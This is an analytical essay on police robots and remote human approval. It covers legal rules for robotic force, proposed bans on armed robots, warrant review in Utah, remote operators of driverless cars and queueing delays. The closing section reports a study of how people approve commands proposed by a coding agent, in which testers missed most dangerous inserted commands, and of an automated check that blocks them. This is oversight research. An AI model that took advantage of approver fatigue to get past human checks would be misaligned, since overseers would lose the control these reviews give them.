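Joh observes that judges have deferred considerably to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear was mistaken. Machines do not feel fear or anger, so she asks whether the law should accept force by robots in fewer circumstances than force by officers.

There is a good case for having a robot wait to see whether a dark object is a gun. An officer who waits may die if it is, while a robot may lose a camera. In Chula Vista, somebody reported a man waving a gun, and police sent a drone. Its operator saw that the "gun" was a cigarette lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed. The drone, which had no weapon, helped because it could get close enough to look without putting anyone at risk.

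A robot can safely wait longer than an officer only if nobody else is in danger. When a man is holding a knife to a hostage's throat, delay endangers the hostage, and a robot has no more time than an officer would. A rule that always made robots wait longer would therefore be a mistake. Robots should have to wait longer only where the law would let an officer act sooner because the officer was in danger.

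A robot that waits also has to recognise when to stop waiting. In *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued that engineers might teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but that the legal rules on force involve much subtler judgements about people and situations. He called on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force against humans. Computer vision has improved greatly since then, so recognising a surrender is now the easier task. Predicting what someone is about to do remains difficult, and experienced officers often get it wrong too.

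A police department could argue that a robot's calm justifies giving it more freedom, and Joh accepts that robots might make better split-second decisions than people. Greater accuracy would be a reason to rely on a robot's judgement more often, but not to excuse its mistakes as generously as the law excuses a frightened officer's.

### From Dallas to San Francisco

Police in the United States have rarely used robots to apply force. Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with one, according to Har and Lauer's *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (2022). In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot five officers dead and wounded several more. After negotiations failed, police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him and detonated it. Joh points out that police had improvised the weapon. A grand jury declined to charge the officers involved.

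The killing was probably lawful under the ordinary rules on deadly force, since Johnson had already killed five people and was still armed. It is harder to show that the killing was necessary. No officer had to come within his reach while the robot approached, so police needed a reason to kill him at that moment beyond the danger of storming his position. They could point to the risk that he would break out or had planted bombs. Parity would leave the question of necessity largely unexamined, because *Graham* requires only that force be reasonable.

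Two months later, Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies used a robot to take a gun away from a barricaded suspect. This less famous incident fits the argument about waiting much better.

San Francisco's supervisors voted on a police robot policy in 2022 because a California law requires police to get local approval for military-style equipment. The city's police had about a dozen working ground robots, none of them armed, and wanted the option of fitting them with explosives. The draft policy let police use robots as deadly force when there was an imminent risk of death to the public or to officers that "outweighs any other force option". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that another part of the policy would let police bring armed robots to every arrest. The deadly-force clause was also flawed because it counted danger to officers even if they could move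 back and leave the robot in place.

The supervisors added a condition that police must first try other methods or conclude that those methods would not work, and required approval from one of a few senior officers. They then passed the policy eight to three. A week later, after a public outcry, they voted unanimously to ban deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee, as Wessling recounts in The Robot Report.

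San Franciscans could object to a public vote, but New York City's police acquired a Knightscope patrol robot and Boston Dynamics' Spot without the city council's authorisation, using money from seized assets. The Policing Project's *Accountability* guidelines say that regulation, not individual departments, should determine how police may use robots. Friedman founded the project, which is based at New York University. He and his co-authors would have lawmakers authorise narrowly defined types of robot, so that police have to ask again when the technology changes. Joh would prefer uniform national policies and suggests attaching conditions to federal grants, since the federal government cannot simply order local police to adopt a policy. Local approval gives residents more influence, but a robot could then be legal in one town and banned in the next.

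### Which laws bind the police?

In 2015, North Dakota's legislature considered a bill to ban all weapons on police drones. After a police association lobbied legislators, they narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, so state law did not prohibit drones armed with pepper spray or Tasers.

Federal law is stricter, but it may not rule this out. Since 2018, nobody may fly a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The statute's definition depends on whether a weapon can readily cause death or serious injury, so a company might argue that its pepper-spray drone isn't covered, although Isaacs and colleagues describe the law as a ban on weaponised drones. A bill on de-escalation drones, S. 4309, is also before Congress.

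Other states have disagreed about whether a ban should cover the police. A New York bill was aimed at civilians, while a Montana bill would also have covered local police, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, a bill on weaponised robotic devices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote for EFF that Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots. This is a little too sweeping, since seven states, including North Dakota, had legislated on armed drones by 2023. But it is close to the truth for ground robots and for weapons that are not supposed to kill.

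Manufacturers' own promises have filled part of the gap. Boston Dynamics' terms forbid customers to use its robots as weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that other companies, including the drone maker Skydio, had similar measures, but warned that laws were still needed. In June 2026 Adam Bry of Skydio said on a podcast that the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such bans by companies "misguided". Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, inferred that Skydio would not restrict its other customers either. That inference may go too far, because Bry was answering a question about the military, but the episode shows how easily a company can reverse such a policy.

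### The Massachusetts bill

The strictest recent proposal is a Massachusetts bill, which the state House passed 155 to 1 on May 20 (Ron Mariano, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills*, 2026). In mid-July it was still in the Senate's Ways and Means committee, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Formal sessions were due to end on July 31. Legislators can still pass bills in informal sessions after that, but one member's objection can usually block a bill. No report of the Massachusetts bill's enactment had appeared by early December.

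The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would criminalize making, selling, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon, and a first conviction would carry at least 18 months in custody. Its House supporters mostly talked about civilians. Representative Michael Day cited a Tennessee man who had prepared to bomb an electricity substation by drone, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette.

The bill would still restrict the police severely. They could use an armed robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. They could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the bill has no exception for using the robot's weapon on the hostage-taker, so it would not allow what the Dallas police did. Some summaries say more loosely that police could use armed robots against imminent threats.

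A separate clause would forbid anyone, "whether or not acting under color of law", to use a robot to physically restrain a person or attempt to. This includes officials, so a police robot, armed or not, could not hold a suspect whom the officer beside it could lawfully hold. The clause is much stricter than parity and amounts to answering no to the first of the three questions. It could also do harm, because it has no emergency exception for, say, a robot that pins an attacker to a wall.

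The same clause would matter in a private warehouse yard. The bill does not define "physically restrain", so a prosecutor could argue that a robot parked across the only exit restrains the person inside. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages and recover their legal fees.

The bill would also require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Day described this rule as covering any drone or robot, but the text applies only to robots that carry a weapon or "disrupter technology". Unarmed camera drones, which are far more common, would be subject only to the general law on searches. According to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, an earlier version required a warrant when a robot entered private property, except in emergencies.

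### Drones against school shooters

A Texas company called Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in schools in Florida and Georgia in the fall of 2026. The drones would be kept inside the building, and remote pilots would send them at an attacker before police arrive. They would swarm, distract and crash into the attacker, and shoot irritants.

The case for giving a machine latitude to protect other people is strongest when someone is already killing children. Deadly force would be lawful, and another person may die with every second of delay. A drone might also save the attacker's life by delaying them until police can make an arrest. A private company's pilots don't have police powers, but the ordinary right to defend others would probably cover them if they had identified the right person.

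That last condition is hard to guarantee. A school under attack may contain a plain-clothes officer with a pistol, or a teacher who has just taken the gun away. EFF warns that the drones could hurt bystanders and people trying to help, and asks what happens if the attacker fires at a small moving drone while pupils are running away behind it. The demonstrations it has seen online mostly involve drones crashing into stationary mannequins. A fair test would use moving role-players, including several with replica guns who play people with a legitimate reason to be armed, and count how often the pilots targeted the wrong person.

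EFF worries more broadly that using armed drones in schools will make people used to them, and that police will then want them for other work. The worry is reasonable, but it supports a narrow law as much as a complete ban. Legislators could allow such drones only against a person who is shooting people, and require new legislation for any other use. The FAA's rules may help little here, since the agency generally does not regulate indoor flights.

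### The argument over remote, less-lethal force

Isaacs and colleagues set out, then criticise, a more general case for arming police robots with Tasers or pepper spray. Supporters argue that fear and stress impair an officer's judgement at the scene, while an operator at a safe distance can think more clearly. With a robot, police could hold their fire in ambiguous situations, gain time for a negotiator and choose a less dangerous weapon. A Taser works only at fairly short range, so an officer facing an armed person often can't use one safely, but a robot could get close enough. Both the officer and the suspect might then survive an encounter that would otherwise end in gunfire.

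Opponents expect the same safe distance to make force too easy. Stanley (2022), writing for the ACLU, argues that police should never use robots to "kill, subdue, push, constrain, or otherwise control or harm people". The Common Dreams version of the essay (2022) says that tools which make force remote and free of risk for the operator will inevitably lead to its overuse and to more mistakes about the target. Critics also worry that using force through a robot may feel like a video game, according to a Governing article on the Policing Project's framework. EFF wants bans to cover both drones and ground robots, and both less-lethal and deadly weapons, which San Francisco's rule does not.

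There have been too few police robot cases to settle this question. The comparison to video games comes partly from military drone pilots, whose work is different. Isaacs and colleagues also admit that officers deciding together in a control room might be calmer than one officer in an alley, though each might feel less responsible.

Chicago's introduction of ordinary Tasers for patrol officers in 2010 offers some indirect evidence. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger found that officers used Tasers in place of some other kinds of force and that fewer officers got hurt. But they found no reduction in injuries to the public and no evidence that police fired their guns less. Tasers on robots could turn out differently, since a robot can approach an armed person more safely. Still, given the Chicago result, legislators should be cautious about assuming that a less-lethal weapon will replace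 a gun, when it may just as easily replace a few more minutes of talking. Joh also cites at least 48 deaths in 2015 in incidents where US police used Tasers.

In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes the Taser, rejected the company's plan for a Taser drone. Axon announced the drone anyway after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and most of the board resigned, including Friedman. The company then paused the project. Friedman and his co-authors still think a strong case exists for never arming police robots, and they rule out autonomous weapons completely. But they expect some places to allow remote force, and suggest four conditions for it:

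- Operators must make serious efforts to de-escalate, since they are not in danger.
- Police may use robotic force only where it lets them replace lethal force with something less lethal.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it follows the guidelines.
- Someone independent reviews every use of force, in public.

The second condition does the most to address the Chicago problem, but it needs a firmer test because an operator can always claim that an officer would otherwise have had to shoot. Lawmakers could allow a robot to use a weapon only when the facts would already justify deadly force by an officer, without counting any danger the officer could avoid by staying away. Under that rule, a police robot could use its Taser on a gunman threatening a hostage, but not on a silent trespasser who refuses to leave a yard.

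## Approval by a second person in policing

A supervisor who had to unlock a robot's weapon would do a job the law already gives to judges and senior police officers, who decide whether someone else may search a house, keep a suspect in a cell or bring guns to an incident.

### Why the officer does not decide alone

One evening in the 1940s, an informer told a Seattle detective, Lieutenant Belland, that people were smoking opium in the Europe Hotel. Belland went there with four federal narcotics agents, and all of them recognised the smell coming from Room 1. They knocked, and a woman named Johnson let them in. Belland told her to consider herself under arrest because they were going to search the room. They found opium and smoking equipment that was still warm.

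In *Johnson v. United States*, the US Supreme Court overturned Johnson's conviction because the officers had no warrant, even though they had correctly identified the smell of opium. Justice Jackson (1948) accepted that a magistrate might have issued a warrant based on the smell, but objected that the police had drawn the conclusion themselves. The Fourth Amendment gives that task to someone neutral, because a police officer is engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". If good evidence could excuse the lack of a warrant, people's homes would be secure only at the discretion of the police.

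This argument applies even to honest, careful officers. A detective who has spent an evening following a smell wants it to lead to a crime, and will find it hard to notice that the evidence is weak.

The government's only reason for not getting a warrant was that it would have been inconvenient and caused a slight delay. Jackson called such reasons "never very convincing". Nobody was fleeing, and the place they searched could not be moved. The only evidence that might have disappeared was the fumes, which the officers could not have collected to present in court.

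### The search warrant and the emergency exception

To get a search warrant, an American police officer swears an affidavit, a written statement describing the place, the things the officer expects to find there and the facts that amount to probable cause. A judge or magistrate reads it and approves or refuses the warrant, normally without hearing from the person whose home it is, since a warning would give that person time to hide the evidence. A warrant must be specific, so permission to look for a large stolen television does not allow police to go through small drawers. After the search, the officers file a list of what they took. A defence lawyer can later challenge the affidavit, the warrant and the list.

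Officers who cannot reach a judge ordinarily may not search unless there is an emergency, such as a chase, an injured person inside or evidence about to be destroyed. Later in 1948, in *McDonald v. United States*, the Supreme Court said that when there is no emergency, police need compelling reasons to search without a warrant. The officer decides on the spot whether there is an emergency, and a court examines that decision only if someone challenges it.

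This exception applies in fewer cases when police can get approval quickly. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat every drunk-driving blood test as an emergency, even though alcohol steadily disappears from the blood. One reason was that police in many places could by then get a warrant by phone or computer.

Police can sometimes keep evidence from being destroyed while they wait for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), a woman told officers that her husband had hidden marijuana under the couch in their trailer. One officer kept the husband from going back inside alone for about two hours while another went for a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld this because the police had probable cause, feared he would destroy the drugs, and restricted him much less than an immediate search would have.

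### The detention clock in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales can hold an arrested person without charge for up to four days, but only if increasingly senior people agree. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 sets the deadlines. Terrorism cases have separate, longer limits.

| Deadline | Who decides | What they must be satisfied of |
|---|---|---|
| On arrival at the station | A custody officer, normally a sergeant | There is not yet enough evidence to charge, and detention is necessary to secure evidence or to question the suspect |
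| 6 hours after that decision, then at least every 9 hours | An inspector who is not directly involved in the case | Detention is still necessary |
| 24 hours, usually counted from arrival | A superintendent, who can extend detention to 36 hours | The offence is serious enough for the Crown Court, detention is still necessary, and the investigation is moving quickly |
| 36 hours | A magistrates' court, which can extend it in stages to 96 hours | The same conditions |
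| 96 hours | Nobody can extend it | Police must charge or release the suspect |

The custody officer must not be involved in the investigation. If a more senior officer disagrees with the custody officer's decision, a superintendent must settle it. At a review, the inspector must give the suspect, if awake, or the suspect's lawyer a chance to object. Magistrates hear more than the inspector does, because police must apply on oath and give the suspect a written copy of their case, and the suspect's lawyer can argue against the application.

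The rules for when nobody is available differ by stage. An inspector's review can be late if no reviewing officer is free, but it must take place as soon as practicable, and the reason goes into the custody record. The superintendent's deadline has no such allowance, so if no superintendent has approved an extension by 24 hours, police must charge the suspect or let them go. At 36 hours, police get up to six more hours if it was not practicable for a court to sit sooner.

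Courts have enforced these deadlines even when approval on time would not have changed the outcome. In *Roberts v Chief Constable of Cheshire* (1999), an inspector carried out a review two hours and twenty minutes late. The Court of Appeal held that the police had unlawfully imprisoned Roberts for that time, although he would have stayed in custody if the review had been on time. He received £500 in damages. Under a later Supreme Court decision, the police would probably have to pay him only a nominal sum.

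### Who sends armed police

Most police officers in England and Wales do not carry guns. Under national guidance from the College of Policing, a trained commander decides whether to send armed officers. The commander needs reason to suppose that officers may have to protect themselves or others from someone who has a gun or another potentially lethal weapon, or who is otherwise extremely dangerous.

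A strategic firearms commander, usually a superintendent or someone more senior, approves a planned armed operation. For a sudden incident, the approver is often an inspector in the control room, working from emergency calls, police records and reports from officers at the scene. The inspector must tell the strategic commander as soon as practicable, and the commander can then confirm or change the decision. Training for the role matters as well as rank. If waiting would put lives at risk, armed officers already on patrol may act without approval. The commanders' logs and the control-room recordings remain as evidence.

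The approval covers sending armed officers, but each officer who fires must still justify their own shot. Police fired at people in about ten of the roughly 18,000 armed operations in England and Wales in the year to March 2023, according to Home Office figures.

Approval from a distance can also fail badly. On 22 July 2005, the day after attempted bombings in London, surveillance officers followed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, from a block of flats linked to a suspect. They never firmly identified him. A senior officer in a control room at Scotland Yard ordered armed police to stop him getting onto an Underground train. The armed officers reached him in the carriage, mistook him for a suicide bomber and shot him dead. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police of a health and safety offence over the operation, but added that the commander bore no personal blame.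 She had the rank and the training, but the people reporting to her were unsure who the man was, and the officers who shot him did not know the extent of that uncertainty.

### How Utah's judges review warrants

The best data on how a second person's approval works in practice come from Utah. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 warrant applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

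Utah handles nearly all of its warrants online. An officer picks a template, fills in the facts, the place to be searched and the items sought, and describes their own experience in a passage known as the "hero statement". The system then alerts the on-call judge, at any hour. It records, to the second, when the judge first opens the application and when the judge decides. The researchers counted the time between the two as the review.

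| Outcome | Applications | Fastest 10% took at most | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

*Times are in minutes and seconds. The means leave out 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours.*

Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. The law professor Máximo Langer points out in a review for Jotwell that including those lowers the rates to about 90% and 97%.

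The researchers concluded that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. A typical affidavit had 979 words, which would take about four minutes to read at an ordinary adult speed of 238 words a minute. But only about 465 of those words stated the facts of the case, and those would take two minutes. A judge who spent the median time on a typical application could therefore have read the facts once and had a little time left to think about them.

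This defence does not work for the fastest approvals. Excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, 1,863 approvals took a minute or less, and their affidavits were about as long as the others. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock search at night, on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words. Another spent 39 seconds on a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not say whose phone it was, so read literally, it let police seize any phone of that description.

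Judges also offered the researchers several innocent explanations for the speed, but accounting for most of them made little difference. Excluding drunk-driving warrants, which are short and repetitive, raised the median approval time only from 2 minutes 50 seconds to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmissions raised it by three seconds. Across all approved warrants, the length of an affidavit was barely correlated with review time (0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But when the researchers controlled for the judge's background, the district and the type of warrant, every additional 600 words went with about one more minute of review, so the judges were not simply ignoring the affidavits.

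Computers are not the main reason warrant proceedings are fast either. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which observers watched 84 proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

### The study's limits and the judges' reply

The study has no benchmark for how long a proper review takes, or for how many applications deserved approval. The state did not keep the text of denied applications, so nobody could compare them with the approved ones. The recorded times are upper limits, because a judge may open an application and then do something else. Some judges reported that the software had cut them off during a review. The researchers found no sign that this reset the recorded time, but acknowledged that their version of the data would probably not have shown it. The figures also predate the pandemic and come from one state.

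Utah's judiciary rejected the findings in April 2026 in a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). It said that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. Its own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. The KSL report does not explain how the judiciary calculated this average or what the inaccuracies were.

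An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. A few very long reviews, including some where the judge left the page open while doing something else, can raise the average without affecting the typical case. The study's average was about nine minutes without the 17 extreme cases and would have been nearly 23 with them. In earlier figures from the same system, reported by Utah Public Radio, the average was about eight minutes, although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three. The judiciary could respond to the main finding by publishing its median and the share of approvals that took less than a minute.

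### Does a 98% approval rate mean that nobody is checking?

A high approval rate could mean that judges sign whatever they receive. It could also mean that officers submit few weak applications because they expect a judge to read them. In that case, the review requirement prevents many more weak applications than judges refuse.

Suppose officers in each of two counties consider 1,000 searches, 200 of which have too little evidence to support them. In the first county, judges read warrant applications carefully, so officers drop 180 of the weak cases before applying. In the second, officers have noticed that judges barely read the applications.

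| | Careful judges | Careless judges |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applications, all approved | 800 | 800 |
| Weak applications submitted | 20 | 200 |
| Weak applications refused | 18 | 20 |
| Weak applications approved | 2 | 180 |
| Overall approval rate | 97.8% | 98.0% |

The approval rates are almost identical, but the second county carries out 90 times as many unjustified searches. We therefore cannot tell from Utah's 98% approval rate which county Utah resembles. English custody officers hardly ever refuse to detain someone a colleague has arrested, and this old finding about the detention clock has the same problem.

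Other evidence from Utah is mixed. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found that most were justified but several had very weak grounds. In one, a judge let police take DNA from two people in a car because a stolen gun was under a seat, although the affidavit did not explain what the DNA was for. Prosecutors check some applications before submission, which would screen out weak ones. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, which suggests that judges slow down when something looks wrong, though they may spend part of the extra time writing the reason that the system requires.

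The differences between judges are harder to explain away. Within the same district, some judges approved nearly every application and others less than 80%. Police officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited to apply until a more favourable judge came on duty. This shows that officers think about who will review their applications. But if they can choose when to apply, the screening is only as strict as the most lenient judge they are willing to wait for.

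Later court cases do not settle the question. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 7,500 criminal cases in which defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69%. The rate could be low because most searches were sound, but US courts also often admit evidence from a faulty warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith.

Better data could separate the two explanations:

- **Test applications.** With the judges' general consent, a court could occasionally slip in a fictitious application with a serious flaw and count how often judges catch it. This would measure attention directly.
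- **Blind second readings.** Independent lawyers could read a random sample of approved and denied applications without knowing the outcome. Utah would first have to keep the denied ones.
- **Search results.** If police find what they were looking for as often after a one-minute review as after a ten-minute one, the short reviews are less worrying. A successful search can still have started from a guess, so this cannot be the only measure.
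- **Changes of judge.** If a court assigned judges at random, researchers could see whether officers submit fewer or better-supported applications when a strict one is on duty. That would be good evidence of screening.

Test applications seem the most useful of these because they show how the approver handles a bad request, without requiring a guess at how many requests are bad. The researchers are already studying the results of searches and officers' choice of judge.

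### What a checkpoint needs

The person who approves an action should have no stake in its going ahead. A judge is more independent of an investigation than an inspector from the same force, though the inspector is easier to reach at night. The applicant also should not be able to choose the approver. Officers who can see a fixed rota can wait for an approver they prefer, so urgent requests should go to whoever is on duty and less urgent ones to a judge picked at random.

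The approver also needs enough information, and most of it usually comes from the applicant. Before police killed Breonna Taylor in her Louisville home in 2020, a judge had approved the search and four others in 12 minutes. A former detective later pleaded guilty to conspiring to falsify the application. A slower reading might have exposed weak reasoning, but not necessarily a lie. English magistrates are better placed when they extend detention, because the suspect's lawyer can contradict the police. Where nobody can speak for the other side, the approver should at least be able to see some of the original evidence, not just the applicant's summary. Approvers also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but the researchers found no routine arrangement for telling judges whether the searches they approved had found anything.

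The time a judge needs depends on the request. Two minutes may be enough for a routine blood test, but not for sending armed officers into someone's home at night. De Figueiredo and colleagues point out that a compulsory waiting period would delay the officer, and the judge might still not read the request. They prefer more staff and random audits by other judges. Utah's on-call judges also handle arrest warrants, bail and protective orders during the same shift, so limiting how many requests one person handles might help more than setting a minimum time for each.

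Finally, the approver must really be able to refuse, and a refusal must last until something relevant changes. Utah officers may resubmit a denied application, which is sensible if they have added the missing facts, but officers submitted one 17 times. Silence must also not count as approval. Police cannot search a house without a warrant or an emergency, and without a superintendent's extension they must release or charge the suspect.

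Refusing approval is much harder when refusal is dangerous. A commander who will not send armed police may leave unarmed officers facing a gunman, so the rules let armed officers on patrol act alone to save a life. The husband outside his trailer in *McArthur* was an easier case, because both he and the evidence were safe while everyone waited. A checkpoint is most useful when there is a safe way to wait. Otherwise, the rules have to set out in advance what the officer at the scene may do before getting an answer.

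## Approval by a remote human for a machine

An officer who applies for a warrant can leave a colleague at the door while the judge reads the application. A patrol robot that needs approval sends its request to an operator who may be handling requests from several other machines, and it has to do something on its own until the answer arrives.

### Four ways to involve a remote human

Companies and police departments involve remote humans in four main ways, and one machine may use several of them.

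| Form | What the human sees | What the human decides | What stays with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct driving | Live video and the machine's status | Every movement | Little beyond built-in limits, such as a top speed |
| Approval of each proposed action | The situation and the machine's plan | Whether the plan may go ahead | Making the plan and carrying it out |
| Supervision with a power to stop | Live feeds from one or more machines | When to step in | Everything until then |
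| Answering questions | A question, with camera images | The answer | When to ask, and what to do with the answer |

Driverless-vehicle companies have described their arrangements in the most detail, because Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about their remote staff in February 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its staff to giving information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla's staff may drive a car themselves as a last resort, according to Tesla's reply, but they can take over only at 2 mph or less and can go no faster than 10 mph. At Motional, a car that meets something unusual stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests another path. The agent can see through the exterior cameras but not into the cabin. Zoox's agents can also see the car's planned actions.

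Waymo's remote agents mostly respond to queries from cars. They do not watch any car continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they cannot help when a car misjudges a situation with high confidence and sends no query. A supervisor with a stop button could in principle catch that mistake, but would have to notice it without a prompt, after hours without incident.

The Policing Project would let police robots avoid obstacles on their own but have human operators decide where they patrol and how they interact with people. Only a human could hold a conversation through the robot, after giving their name and agency. If the warehouse company adopted this rule, an operator would have to speak to the silent stranger personally. That might work better than a recording, but it could occupy the operator for several minutes.

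A remote human can also turn a machine's correct decision into a wrong one. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

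All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. It also raises the question of whether the agent had a US driving licence. The lack of one is probably not the explanation, since the Waymo staff who may hold only a foreign licence work in the Philippines. The larger problem is that wrong advice from one human was enough to move a car that had been right to stop. At a checkpoint, a robot should need an operator's approval for a serious action, but that approval should never be enough on its own. If the robot's own sensors contradict the operator, it should stay where it is and ask somebody else.

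### How long a request waits

Suppose one operator serves ten robots. Each robot makes two requests an hour, and each request takes two minutes on average to handle. The resulting 20 requests keep the operator busy for 40 minutes of every hour, or two-thirds of the time. Because requests come at irregular intervals, many still arrive while the operator is dealing with another one.

The standard model of a single queue assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour, μ is the number the operator could handle per hour, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait is:

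W = ρ / (μ − λ) = (2/3) / (30 − 20) = 1/15 of an hour, or four minutes

Handling takes another two minutes, so the robot gets its answer after six minutes on average. A third of requests get immediate attention, but about one in eight waits for more than ten minutes. The wait rises steeply as the company adds robots:

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% of the time | 1 minute |
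| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 15 or more | All the time | Grows without limit |

With 20 robots, 40 requests arrive each hour and the operator can handle 30, so the backlog grows by about 10 an hour. The model overstates the backlog because a waiting robot will not usually make new requests. Allowing for this, the average wait is about two minutes with 10 robots and 10 minutes with 20. In the larger fleet, nearly six robots are stopped at any given moment.

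Even a two-minute approval is far too slow for a confrontation. The Florida deputy shot Roger Fortson three seconds after Fortson opened his door, and Officer Felix fired two seconds after stepping onto Barnes's car. In four minutes, the stranger in the warehouse yard could walk about 300 metres.

Collisions leave even less time for remote approval. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, or about seven and a half metres a second, shortly before it braked and hit a child, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services after the impact. An agent watching the car beforehand could hardly have helped. Waymo's typical one-way network delay in the United States is 150 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed moves more than a metre, and the agent would still have had to understand the picture and react. A remote human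 can decide whether a robot should start following someone, but the robot has to brake by itself if that person steps in front of it.

A company can shorten the wait by letting operators share their robots. If two operators share twenty robots, each is still busy two-thirds of the time, but the average wait falls from four minutes to about a minute and a half. If ten share a hundred robots, it falls to about six seconds. Waymo pools its agents this way. In February 2026 it had about 70 on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, and it told Markey that an answer takes seconds on average. The drawback for a security company is that the operator who picks up the request may never have seen the site and may not know that drivers often turn up early.

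### When every machine asks at once

Sharing remote human approvers works well only if the robots need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

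Over 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the city transport authority's account of a later hearing. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters. Stalls like these can happen when many cars need an answer at once. If 1,500 cars each send one question and 70 agents take a minute over each answer, the last car waits more than 20 minutes, even if the agents have nothing else to do.

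Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about power outages so that they can proceed "more decisively". This reduced the number of requests to remote humans by returning some decisions to the machine. That is reasonable for a dead traffic light, where the rule is simple and the car had usually been coping, but it would be a poor way to shorten a queue of requests for permission to touch people.

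Outsiders cannot do this arithmetic for a real fleet. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars in operation, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

Police drone programmes are heading the same way. According to Lawrence, the expansion that Skydio's Adam Bry describes depends on more reliable aircraft, autonomous flight and specialised models. Bry sells drones, but he has a point about flying. Nobody needs to steer a drone all the way to an address, but judging what is happening there takes a person's full attention. A serious incident may also need several drones at once, so demands on a shared pilot will tend to come in bursts, as they did in San Francisco. A department could let one pilot launch several drones but require a separate observer for each drone that is watching a person.

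### Do people check what they approve?

A short queue achieves little if the operator approves every request. The best recent evidence comes from AI agents that write software. Anthropic's Claude Code has traditionally asked its user for permission before running many commands, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with Utah's judges and their warrants, the rate alone does not show that users approve without checking, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

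But Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous request. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, and once in each session the software replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had missed.

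The testers had no project to lose, and Anthropic was defending its decision to make the automated check the default. An operator who can see a frightened person on a screen may also be more alert than a programmer looking at a line of code. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were low from the start. Part of the decline could come from hasty testers, who would get through more requests and so make more of the later decisions. The more obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because almost every request is fine.

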